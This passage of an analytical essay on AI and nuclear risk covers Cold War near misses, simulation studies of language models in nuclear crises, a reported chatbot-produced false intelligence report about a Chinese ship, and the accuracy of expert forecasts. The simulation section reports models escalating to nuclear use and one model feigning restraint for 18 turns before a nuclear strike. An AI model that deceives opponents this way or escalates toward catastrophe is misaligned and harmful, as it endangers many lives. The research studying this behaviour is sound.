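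The political scientist Scott Sagan made the most thorough study of such cases in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He used declassified documents and interviews to compare two theories about organizations that run dangerous technology. According to one, an organization can be extremely safe if it makes safety a priority, builds in backups, trains constantly and learns from its mistakes. According to the other, the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", some serious accidents are bound to happen when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and failures spread quickly, however careful the staff are.

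Sagan found many near misses that fit Perrow's theory. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. Three days later, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida because a satellite came into view while operators were running a test tape of such an attack.

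The New Jersey case is strong evidence against the idea that organizations learn from their mistakes, because test data fooled the warning system again in 1979. Sagan also argued that backups can create dangers of their own. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near the Thule radar base in Greenland. It was in the air partly to watch the base, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. If it had hit the radar station and a bomb had gone off, the accident would have looked very much like a Soviet attack.

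Todd La Porte, who studied highly reliable organizations, replied that Sagan had set up a straw man. La Porte and his colleagues had described how some organizations avoid disasters for long periods, and had never promised that this would always work. The reply is fair, but the dispute is hard to settle because the absence of an accidental nuclear war is what one would expect whether the organizations were very safe or were moderately dangerous and had been lucky.

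None of these incidents involved modern AI, so they are not evidence of how often an AI system will raise a false alarm. They do show that bad data can look exactly like good data, and that adding a safeguard can make a system more complicated. Both points apply to software that combines warning data, but such software might also have noticed that the attack shown on screens in 1979 matched an exercise.

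### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can study how AI behaves in a nuclear crisis by running repeated simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London did this with three language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers that loosely resembled the Cold War rivals. One had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leadership more willing to take risks. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

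On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention, and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. They saw descriptions of the options, without numbers. Occasionally the program replaced one side's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident, and told only that side.

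Singer's figure of 95 percent for nuclear use comes from this study. In Payne's overview of the games, however, 95 percent is the share in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling. This covers alerts, posturing and demonstrations, and does not require using a weapon. Payne counts nuclear use from the point on the ladder where a side uses tactical weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Claude reached that point in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent.

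Singer's 95 percent may still be right as the share of games in which at least one side used a nuclear weapon. If a game against a copy counts twice, each model led a country 14 times, so the percentages correspond to 12, 11 and 9 cases of nuclear use, or 32 out of 42. Those cases came from between 16 and 21 of the 21 games, and 95 percent would be 20 games. But a model in charge of a country used nuclear weapons only 76 percent of the time, while a reader who hears "95 percent" will probably imagine that it almost always does. Full strategic nuclear war happened only three times, though the reader may also imagine the destruction of cities. In two of those three games, the accident rule had raised GPT-5.2's choice to the top of the ladder, and only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

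Even the lower figures are alarming, and some of the details are more so. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline, but it used them in every game with one. In one game with a deadline, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then chose a broad nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned the campaign into full-scale war.

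The differences between the models don't mean much because there were so few games. The gap between Claude's 86 percent and GPT-5.2's 64 percent is three games. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne accepts that the effect of time pressure can't be completely separated from the effect of the story. The study does show that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of restraint in another, since a laboratory that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it almost too peaceful.

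*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reached a much less alarming result that August with a larger and simpler test. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The others were about arms control, whether a state should build nuclear weapons, and how to respond when another state does. The researchers varied which real country had to decide, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

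In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The combined rate for nuclear threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

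GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the large difference in nuclear use. Part of the difference arises because Payne counted games, which lasted almost 16 turns on average, while the benchmark counted single answers. A model with a 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would choose it at least once in about 27 percent of games of that length. That is still far below the 64 percent Payne found for GPT-5.2, so the rest of the difference presumably comes from the setting. In Payne's games, the model remembers what has happened, can lose, and faces an opponent that keeps escalating, while each benchmark question starts afresh.

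The benchmark also shows that the models' answers are unstable. Five runs of the same escalation prompt all gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear one in another. An official who consulted such a model in a crisis might get the opposite advice by asking again. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies.

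### Playing a leader and advising one

Language models are much more likely to advise officials than to act as president, which no government is known to be planning. Simulations provide weaker evidence about the advisory role.

In Payne's games, the model's choices took effect at once, whereas an adviser first has to persuade somebody. A president can ignore the advice, ask a general, or put off the decision until the next morning. The president might also ask the model for something different, such as a list of the ways Russia could respond. A model that plays an aggressive leader could be good at that, and playing the role convincingly doesn't in itself make it dangerous to ask for advice.

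But a human between the model and the weapons does not necessarily make things safer. Because of automation bias, a tired official may simply follow the model's advice. Advice can also change a decision without anyone following it. In the survey experiment that Slovic and Lin describe, more people supported using a nuclear weapon at all when they saw a very destructive strike beside a less destructive one. A model that lists five options, one of them nuclear, might have a similar effect on a leader who would never have brought up nuclear weapons. This is speculation, but it is a reason to consider more than how often models recommend nuclear use.

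Payne answers the complaint that nobody will put these models in charge by saying that armed forces and foreign ministries are already looking at AI for analysis and planning, so it is important to know how the models reason about conflict. He thinks the games are valuable more for showing that reasoning than for showing who won or how far the models escalated. He also says that simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning, a demanding condition that 21 games between models don't meet.

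The benchmark is closer to an adviser's situation because it asks a model to recommend an action to a state. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody uses, or should use, a language model by giving it multiple-choice questions. They chose the format because it let them change one detail at a time, and because military planners also give leaders a fixed set of options to compare. To see whether the fixed options distorted the results, they repeated some questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 19 percent of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, where they recommended cooperating on certain conditions. The fixed options seem to be a modest problem for the nuclear results and a serious one for the arms control results.

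A harder problem is that neither study compares the models with humans. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in 15 percent of crises could be more or less reckless than the officials it advises. Both papers mention an earlier war game about a conflict between the United States and China, in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues would like experts to answer their scenarios and researchers to study people working with the models. We would learn more about the danger from an experiment that gave only some teams of officials an AI adviser than from more games between models.

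Developers have also replaced most of the models in both studies, so the exact percentages are out of date. Newer models may be more stable, but this would need to be tested.

### The Chinese ship

The closest thing to evidence from the field is the false intelligence report from the war with Iran. CNN broke the story on September 18, 2026, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and other outlets repeated it with very little reporting of their own.

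In the spring, an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East into a chatbot, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarizes CNN's account. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced the false finding that the cargo included nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

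Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the report look like any other. As with the exercise data in 1979, people saw false information in the format they were used to seeing for true information, with no sign on the page or screen that they should treat it differently.

Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation.

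All of this comes from people CNN does not name. Four of them described the plans for an interception. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of those two and a third person said aircraft were in the air. Only one said that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not comment. Four sources are better than one, but readers can't tell whether they saw these events separately or all heard about them from the same colleague.

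Some important facts are also missing. It is unclear whether the chatbot was commercial or built for the government. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that the destination wasn't given either. Not knowing the cargo is a particular problem, because readers have to take it on trust that the intelligence report was wrong. Although this is a good news story rather than an investigation, the account is still believable. It is specific, it embarrasses the institution the sources probably come from, and officials would hardly have called off the operation if they had still believed the intelligence report.

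The claim that it "almost started a war" needs more caution than the rest because it is a judgment about what China would have done after a boarding that never took place. The Maritime Executive wrote in *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident and could, in the wrong circumstances, have led to a wider conflict.

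There is also a precedent from long before analysts had chatbots. In 1993 American intelligence said that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The comparison isn't perfect, since China agreed to that search and an armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been far more dangerous.

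One analyst's mistake passed through an intelligence system and got aircraft into the air, and nobody noticed until the last moment. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before, and that there are no common guidelines for catching them when the military picks targets. Someone alarmed by AI can cite this as evidence, while someone reassured can point out that people caught the mistake before anybody boarded the ship.

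It's hard to choose between these readings because the story leaves out why officials took a second look. If they always check a report's sources before an operation like this, a safeguard worked, although uncomfortably late. If somebody just had a bad feeling, the United States was lucky, and the next report may reach someone less suspicious. It would help even more to know how many intelligence reports analysts now write with AI, how many of those contain serious errors, and how that compares with reports people write without it.

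### What secrecy hides

Somebody in the American government may know these numbers, or could find them out. Outside experts can't, and they learned about the ship only because several people talked to reporters months after the incident. Petrov's false alarm became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so a Western specialist who wrote about Soviet early warning in 1985 did not know about the most important false alarm it had produced. That specialist might have been careful and honest and still too optimistic. Today's specialists are probably in the same position on China, Pakistan and North Korea, and perhaps on AI everywhere.

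Insiders, by contrast, may have evidence that they can't share. A general who says that the warning system is safe may have seen excellent classified test results, or may just trust the people who run it. The public can't tell which, because the general can't show the results. It is reasonable to give the statement some weight, since the general at least had the chance to know, but the listener has to rely on the general's honesty and judgment.

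Insiders may also know less than outsiders imagine. Governments keep secrets from their own staff too, and an officer with access to one program often can't see the next. An analyst whose report turns out to be wrong may never hear about it, and so may miss the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary. Sagan found that military organizations also had reasons to hide their accidents from the public and sometimes from their own superiors. Daniel Ellsberg worked on American nuclear war plans before leaking the Pentagon Papers. In his memoir *Secrets* (2002), he recalled warning Henry Kissinger in 1968 that people who receive a great deal of secret information stop listening to anyone who lacks it, and so stop learning from them.

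Outsiders can let others check their work. Payne put his code and results online, and Jensen and colleagues released their scenarios, prompts and the models' answers, so a skeptic with some programming skill can look for mistakes or rerun the tests. But they tested models that anyone can use, in invented situations. Jensen and colleagues say that a model given an organization's own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently and needs its own tests. Only insiders can run those tests on a military system, so the evidence that the public can check most easily is the least relevant to real nuclear forces.

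Governments can narrow this gap without giving away anything an enemy could use. After the alarm of 1979 and two more in June 1980 caused by a faulty computer chip, the Senate Armed Services Committee disclosed in a published report that the American warning system had produced 3,703 low-level alerts in 18 months. Most were routine, but 147 were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack might be under way. Outsiders could then use real numbers to argue about the danger. Nothing comparable seems to exist for intelligence reports that analysts write with AI.

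## How accurate have expert forecasts been?

An outsider who can't see the secret evidence can still check whether experts' predictions came true, but many predictions are too vague to check. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers understood "a real possibility" as anything from 20 to 80 percent. Williams, Karger and colleagues mention both cases in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) to explain why they asked nuclear specialists for numbers.

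### How to score a forecast

The most common measure of a numerical forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

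A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, so researchers average the scores over many questions. A good average depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 10 percent will happen. The forecaster also has to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. If 12 percent of the countries on a list go on to build nuclear weapons, a forecaster who gave every country a 12 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the countries that build them from the ones that don't.

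The Brier score penalizes forecasters fairly lightly for dismissing an event that then happens. A forecaster who gave the event a 10 percent chance scores 0.81, and one who gave it 1 percent scores 0.98, which isn't much worse. Under a logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. The choice of score matters for nuclear war, where the worst mistake is to dismiss a disaster that then occurs.

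### Tetlock's experts

Much of what researchers know about the accuracy of political experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and often failed to beat a simple rule based on how frequently such events had happened before. Tetlock says his data did not show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although people often cite the book as proof of this.

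He later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments for an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Its most accurate members, the superforecasters, did better than both subject experts and intelligence analysts. Most of the questions were about events in the next few months.

Some of Tetlock's early questions ran for much longer. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. After the last of these periods ended in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons spent only about a minute on each country, but they clearly did better than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When they rated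 a country's chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists.

On a second question, whether national borders would change, specialists did about as well as non-specialists, scoring 0.097 and 0.092, a gap small enough to be chance. There were only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, so the proliferation results are suggestive at best. They are still the best evidence that nuclear specialists can forecast more accurately than other people on at least one question in their own field.

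In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, not counting a warning shot. The eleven specialists gave an average of 5 percent for the next 10 years, 11 percent for 25 years, 29 percent for 50 and 40 percent for 100. The 23 non-specialists gave 13, 18, 30 and 42 percent. (Williams and colleagues call the 50-year figures medians, but the original paper reports means.)

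Nobody used a nuclear weapon before 2022, so the specialists again scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06 for the non-specialists. This time the result means very little, because when an event never happens, the Brier score is just the square of the stated probability. Ranking people by accuracy therefore only ranks them by how low a probability they gave, and anyone who answered zero would have come first. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the scores for a hypothetical history with a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007, in which the specialists did worse than the non-specialists, at 0.85 against 0.73.

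The specialists' forecasts rose from 11 percent after 25 years to 29 percent after 50. This implies a risk of about 20 percent in the second 25 years (1 − 0.71/0.89), which began in 2022, nearly twice that of the first. The estimate is too rough to rely on, because participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything very small to zero. But it does show that the experts who now look vindicated expected the risk to rise.

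### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts in proliferation and national security. Eighty-five replied, including two former defense secretaries and a former director of the CIA. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reports their estimates of the chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. The median estimate was 10 percent for the next five years and 20 percent for the next ten (79 experts answered the ten-year question). Most thought that terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack.

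The ten-year average was higher, at 29.2 percent. CBS News reported that figure as what "the experts estimated", but it depends heavily on a few people. Four respondents said that an attack was certain, and their answers account for about five of the 29 points. Another respondent put the chance at zero. James Scouras, who studies nuclear risk, writes in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that such assessments rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty, as they did here.

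No nuclear attack had happened by 2015. The four respondents who were certain of one were wrong, but the median estimate could still have been right, since an event with a 20 percent chance fails to happen four times out of five. In December 2009, a writer for the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) joked that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid, but a 10 percent estimate can be valid without an attack.

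Lugar also asked the same experts a question with a clearer result: how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The median answer was four within ten years and six within twenty. The true number in both cases was at most one, North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006. Only eight of 77 respondents gave a ten-year figure below two, and only three of 63 gave a twenty-year figure that low.

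Overestimating the spread of nuclear weapons was a real failure, and it is better evidence about the group's judgment than the nuclear attack that didn't happen. Nearly all of these very experienced people erred in the same direction. Their warnings may have helped to prevent what they predicted, since governments did work hard to stop Iran, but that explanation would be more convincing if the estimates had been only slightly too high. Tetlock's specialists also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, though by less than non-specialists did. Predicting which countries are most likely to build a bomb seems to be easier than predicting how many will.

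### Two smaller sets of forecasts

In 2015 the Project for the Study of the 21st Century, a think tank, polled 50 national security experts on the chance of a nuclear conflict that would kill more people than the Second World War. Williams and colleagues give the median as 5 percent over 25 years in their text but 6.8 percent in a table, where the higher figure may be the mean. Nobody can score the forecast until the 25 years end in 2040.

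In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in various risks for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams for months, and could then revise them. The nuclear question covered only disasters that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median forecast for such a disaster by 2050 was 3.4 percent among 13 nuclear specialists and 1.8 percent among 88 superforecasters. By 2100, the medians were 8 and 4 percent.

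The teams disagreed partly because they could not settle how often such events had happened before. Some counted no cases, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were much smaller than the disaster in question. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team wrote that this choice could change the answer tenfold or more.

Some forecasters who counted no past cases of nuclear disaster used the "rule of three", which says that if something has not happened in *n* years, its annual probability is probably below 3/*n*. For 77 years, that limit is about 4 percent, and almost every estimate that specialists seriously defend is below it. Going 77 years without a nuclear disaster is only twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 percent as it is if the risk is 1 percent, so the record is weak evidence for the lower figure. The harmless false alarms of the Cold War also do little to show which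 figure is right.

### The 2024 survey

The largest survey of nuclear specialists is a 2024 study by Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. They asked participants for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among 110 experts, 1 percent among 41 superforecasters and 10 percent among 401 members of the American public.

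To take part, experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Over two rounds, the typical expert spent about seven and a half hours on the questions and the typical superforecaster about thirteen. Both groups also had to explain their answers in writing. People with high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technology and the collapse of arms control. People with low estimates said that deterrence had worked since 1945 and that killing 10 million people would take a large attack on cities, which even a leader at war would want to avoid.

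The experts' estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the experts said 1 percent or less, which was at or below the typical superforecaster's estimate, while another quarter said 18.5 percent or more. Two experts in this survey could differ twentyfold without either being an outlier.

The median expert also thought that fighting between Russia and the United States with at least 500 deaths would roughly triple the risk, and gave such fighting a 5 percent chance by 2030. Experts gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25 percent chance by 2030 and thought it would more than double the risk.

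One of the six general policies in the survey deals with AI. Under it, the five nuclear powers recognized by the nonproliferation treaty would agree on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, and would suspend the use of high-risk models there. The experts clearly favored two of the others. The median expert thought that a secure crisis communications network would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 percent, and that reviews by each nuclear state of how its weapons might be used by accident or mistake would cut it by 20 percent. The experts thought that all six policies together would halve the risk. The survey doesn't estimate how much AI adds to the danger of nuclear war, so citing its 5 percent figure in an argument about AI goes beyond what it measured.

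The survey has other weaknesses. The experts volunteered, and people who worry about nuclear war may be more willing to spend a working day writing about it. Few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and 40 percent were under 35. A third of all participants gave at least one answer that contradicted their other answers or their written reasons, and the researchers dropped those answers. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, the abstract of a later article based on the survey, gives the same medians.

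Superforecasters' answers in the survey are hard to reconcile with those in the 2022 tournament. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 1.8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 1.3 percent for the 21 years to 2045. In 2024 superforecasters gave only a 1 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill 10 million people by 2045. For consistency, the second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any disaster that kills 800 million also kills 10 million. The two groups were not identical, and the tournament took place soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. Even so, a difference between 1 and 2 percent in forecasts like these is probably meaningless.

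The table compares the main forecasts. The last column shows each forecast spread evenly over the period it covers. The events differ in severity.

| Forecast | Who answered | Event | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues, 1997 | 11 proliferation specialists | Use in combat within 50 years | 29% (mean) | 0.7% |
| Lugar, 2005 | 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
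| PS21, 2015 | 50 security experts | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 13 nuclear specialists | A tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
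| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 41 superforecasters | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

### Why waiting until 2045 will not settle it

If there is no nuclear catastrophe by 2045, that will be only very weak evidence for the superforecasters' forecast of 1 percent over the forecast of 5 percent. The chance of avoiding one was 0.99 if the risk was 1 percent and 0.95 if it was 5 percent. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the outcome is on one view than on the other, is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who found the two forecasts equally believable in 2024 should then favor the superforecasters by about 51 to 49.

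The Brier score can't settle whether experts who put the risk of a catastrophe at 5 percent are more accurate than a forecaster who puts it at 1 percent. Even if the true risk is exactly 5 percent, there is a 95 percent chance that no catastrophe happens and the forecaster who said 1 percent gets the better score. A catastrophe would favor the experts' forecast by five to one, but it still wouldn't prove them right.

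The same comparison can be made between Lugar's experts and an imaginary rival who, in 2005, put the chance of an attack within ten years at 2 percent. Ten years without an attack were about 1.2 times as likely under the rival's forecast (0.98/0.80), which shifts even odds to 55 to 45 in the rival's favor. The survey's 79 responses don't count as 79 separate tests, because they all covered the same ten years.

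Very high estimates are easier to test. In 2007 Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, told a congressional hearing that there was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year. A specialist who wrote about terrorist bombs replied in Arms Control Wonk (2007) that such a risk would add up to nearly 90 percent over ten years, and that the true figure was about a tenth of Garwin's. If Garwin's risk had applied every year since, the chance of reaching 2026 without an explosion would have been about 1.4 percent (0.8 to the nineteenth power). On the critic's figure, it would have been 68 percent, almost fifty times higher. The record therefore favors the critic, although Garwin was speaking only about the following year.

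The record of past forecasts can show that people who expect disaster very soon are wrong, but it can't show whether the worried or the relaxed are right among everyone else. Most of the serious disagreement is between those two groups.

### Forecasting a particular crisis

If the overall risk is too hard to judge, experts might do better with a specific crisis. In 2024 researchers ran three workshops for the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). The 36 participants, a mix of nuclear specialists, country specialists and skilled forecasters, studied invented crises set in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and could escalate in five steps: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in its region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on an American state. Participants estimated the chance of moving from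 each step to the next, and could add paths that skipped steps.

For one crisis with China, participants' estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis were repeated every second, one participant's figures would imply an attack after about 11 seconds, while another's would imply a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

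Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps explains part of this. Someone who gives each step a 10 percent chance ends up with a 1 in 100,000 chance of war, while someone who gives each step a 1 percent chance ends up with 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about a single step is ordinary, but over five steps it becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about war. Some participants also had trouble understanding conditional probability, even after practicing it.

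Nuclear specialists were not consistently more or less worried than generalists. The participants also seemed more confident in their numerical estimates than in conversation. They stressed how unpredictable escalation was, but in their estimates a single route accounted for about 70 to 75 percent of the probability of all-out war, and they disagreed about which route.

Governments use such estimates. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that in the fall of 2022, American intelligence agencies put the chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50 percent if Ukraine encircled the Russian troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew before Ukraine could encircle them, so we can't know whether the estimate was good. It seems to have prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The Carnegie Endowment's researchers recommend presenting such figures with the range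 of individual estimates behind them. A president would then at least know whether the analysts had agreed on 50 percent or had split between 5 and 95.

### Forecasts of AI

Forecasts about AI can be checked sooner, and they have been poor. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant's forecasts were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the present trend would continue. Those assumptions had an advantage, since many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

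Progress in AI surprised both the superforecasters and the AI experts. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent. The four errors are related, because people who underestimate AI in general will get all four questions wrong.

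The forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy, so their errors didn't come simply from caution about technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did, and the experts predicted about 60 times as much.

The olympiad result also shows that a surprise can provide much more evidence than a quiet period. It favors the AI experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. For the evidence to favor the superforecasters over the nuclear experts by as much, there would have to be 32 periods in a row like the one from 2024 to 2045 without a catastrophe, or almost 700 years.

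AI experts were better at predicting how capable the software would become, but that is one part of the problem and does not mean they are right about AI and nuclear war. The forecasting record is still a reason to distrust older judgments about what AI could do in a command center, including reassuring ones, if they relied on 2022 expectations of the technology.

A few forecasts deal directly with AI in nuclear systems. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports estimates from top forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus. They gave a 20 percent chance that the United States would make neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, an essential part of its nuclear command and control by 2028 and that the public would learn of it by 2038. For China they gave 15 percent. Because these figures require public disclosure, they can be much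 lower than the chance of adoption alone. One forecaster thought China more likely than the United States to adopt the technology (70 percent versus 60) but the news less likely to come out if it did (15 percent versus 35), so that forecaster's final estimate was about 10 percent for China and 21 percent for the United States.

Forecasters have since become more worried about AI in general. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for the probability of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the public 35 percent. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

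In the nuclear survey, the public was the most worried group and the superforecasters were the least. Here the order is reversed, so superforecasters are not optimistic about every risk. But the events differ greatly in size, and 50 deaths is a low threshold.

The median expert on the panel gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and a 10 percent chance if it progresses rapidly by 2030. Rapid progress means that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are not forecasts of nuclear war, but they depend on how fast AI develops, which forecasters got wrong in 2022.

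### Does forecasting skill carry over to rare disasters?

The case for listening to superforecasters about nuclear war is that they have been right about other questions. Whether that record is relevant depends on how similar those questions are to ones about nuclear war.

There is a good case for trusting expert opinion on AI and nuclear war. Forecasters can test their calibration on small probabilities without waiting for a war. If someone gives 1 percent to each of 500 unrelated events, about five should happen. If 25 happen, the events that person rates at 1 percent are happening 5 percent of the time. Such a test would reveal a habit of exaggerating or dismissing unlikely events, which would probably affect forecasts of war too. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues found that rounding skilled forecasters' numbers into broader categories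 made them less accurate, even in world politics, so small differences between the numbers contained information.

Expert forecasts can be accurate even over long periods. Tetlock's proliferation specialists forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years. Given one country that did and one that didn't, they would have rated the first as more likely to do so about 97 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for generalists, according to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up paper. The specialists' lead grew with the length of the forecast. The paper acknowledges that most of the questions were probably easy.

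One reason to doubt superforecasters' estimates of nuclear war is that most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about the next one to six months, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Forecasters can learn from the frequent answers to those questions, but they have no such feedback on nuclear war. Skilled forecasters also disagree with each other about it. In March 2022, eight people with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and their answers differed by almost seven orders of magnitude. If their skill had carried over fully, their estimates should have been much closer together.

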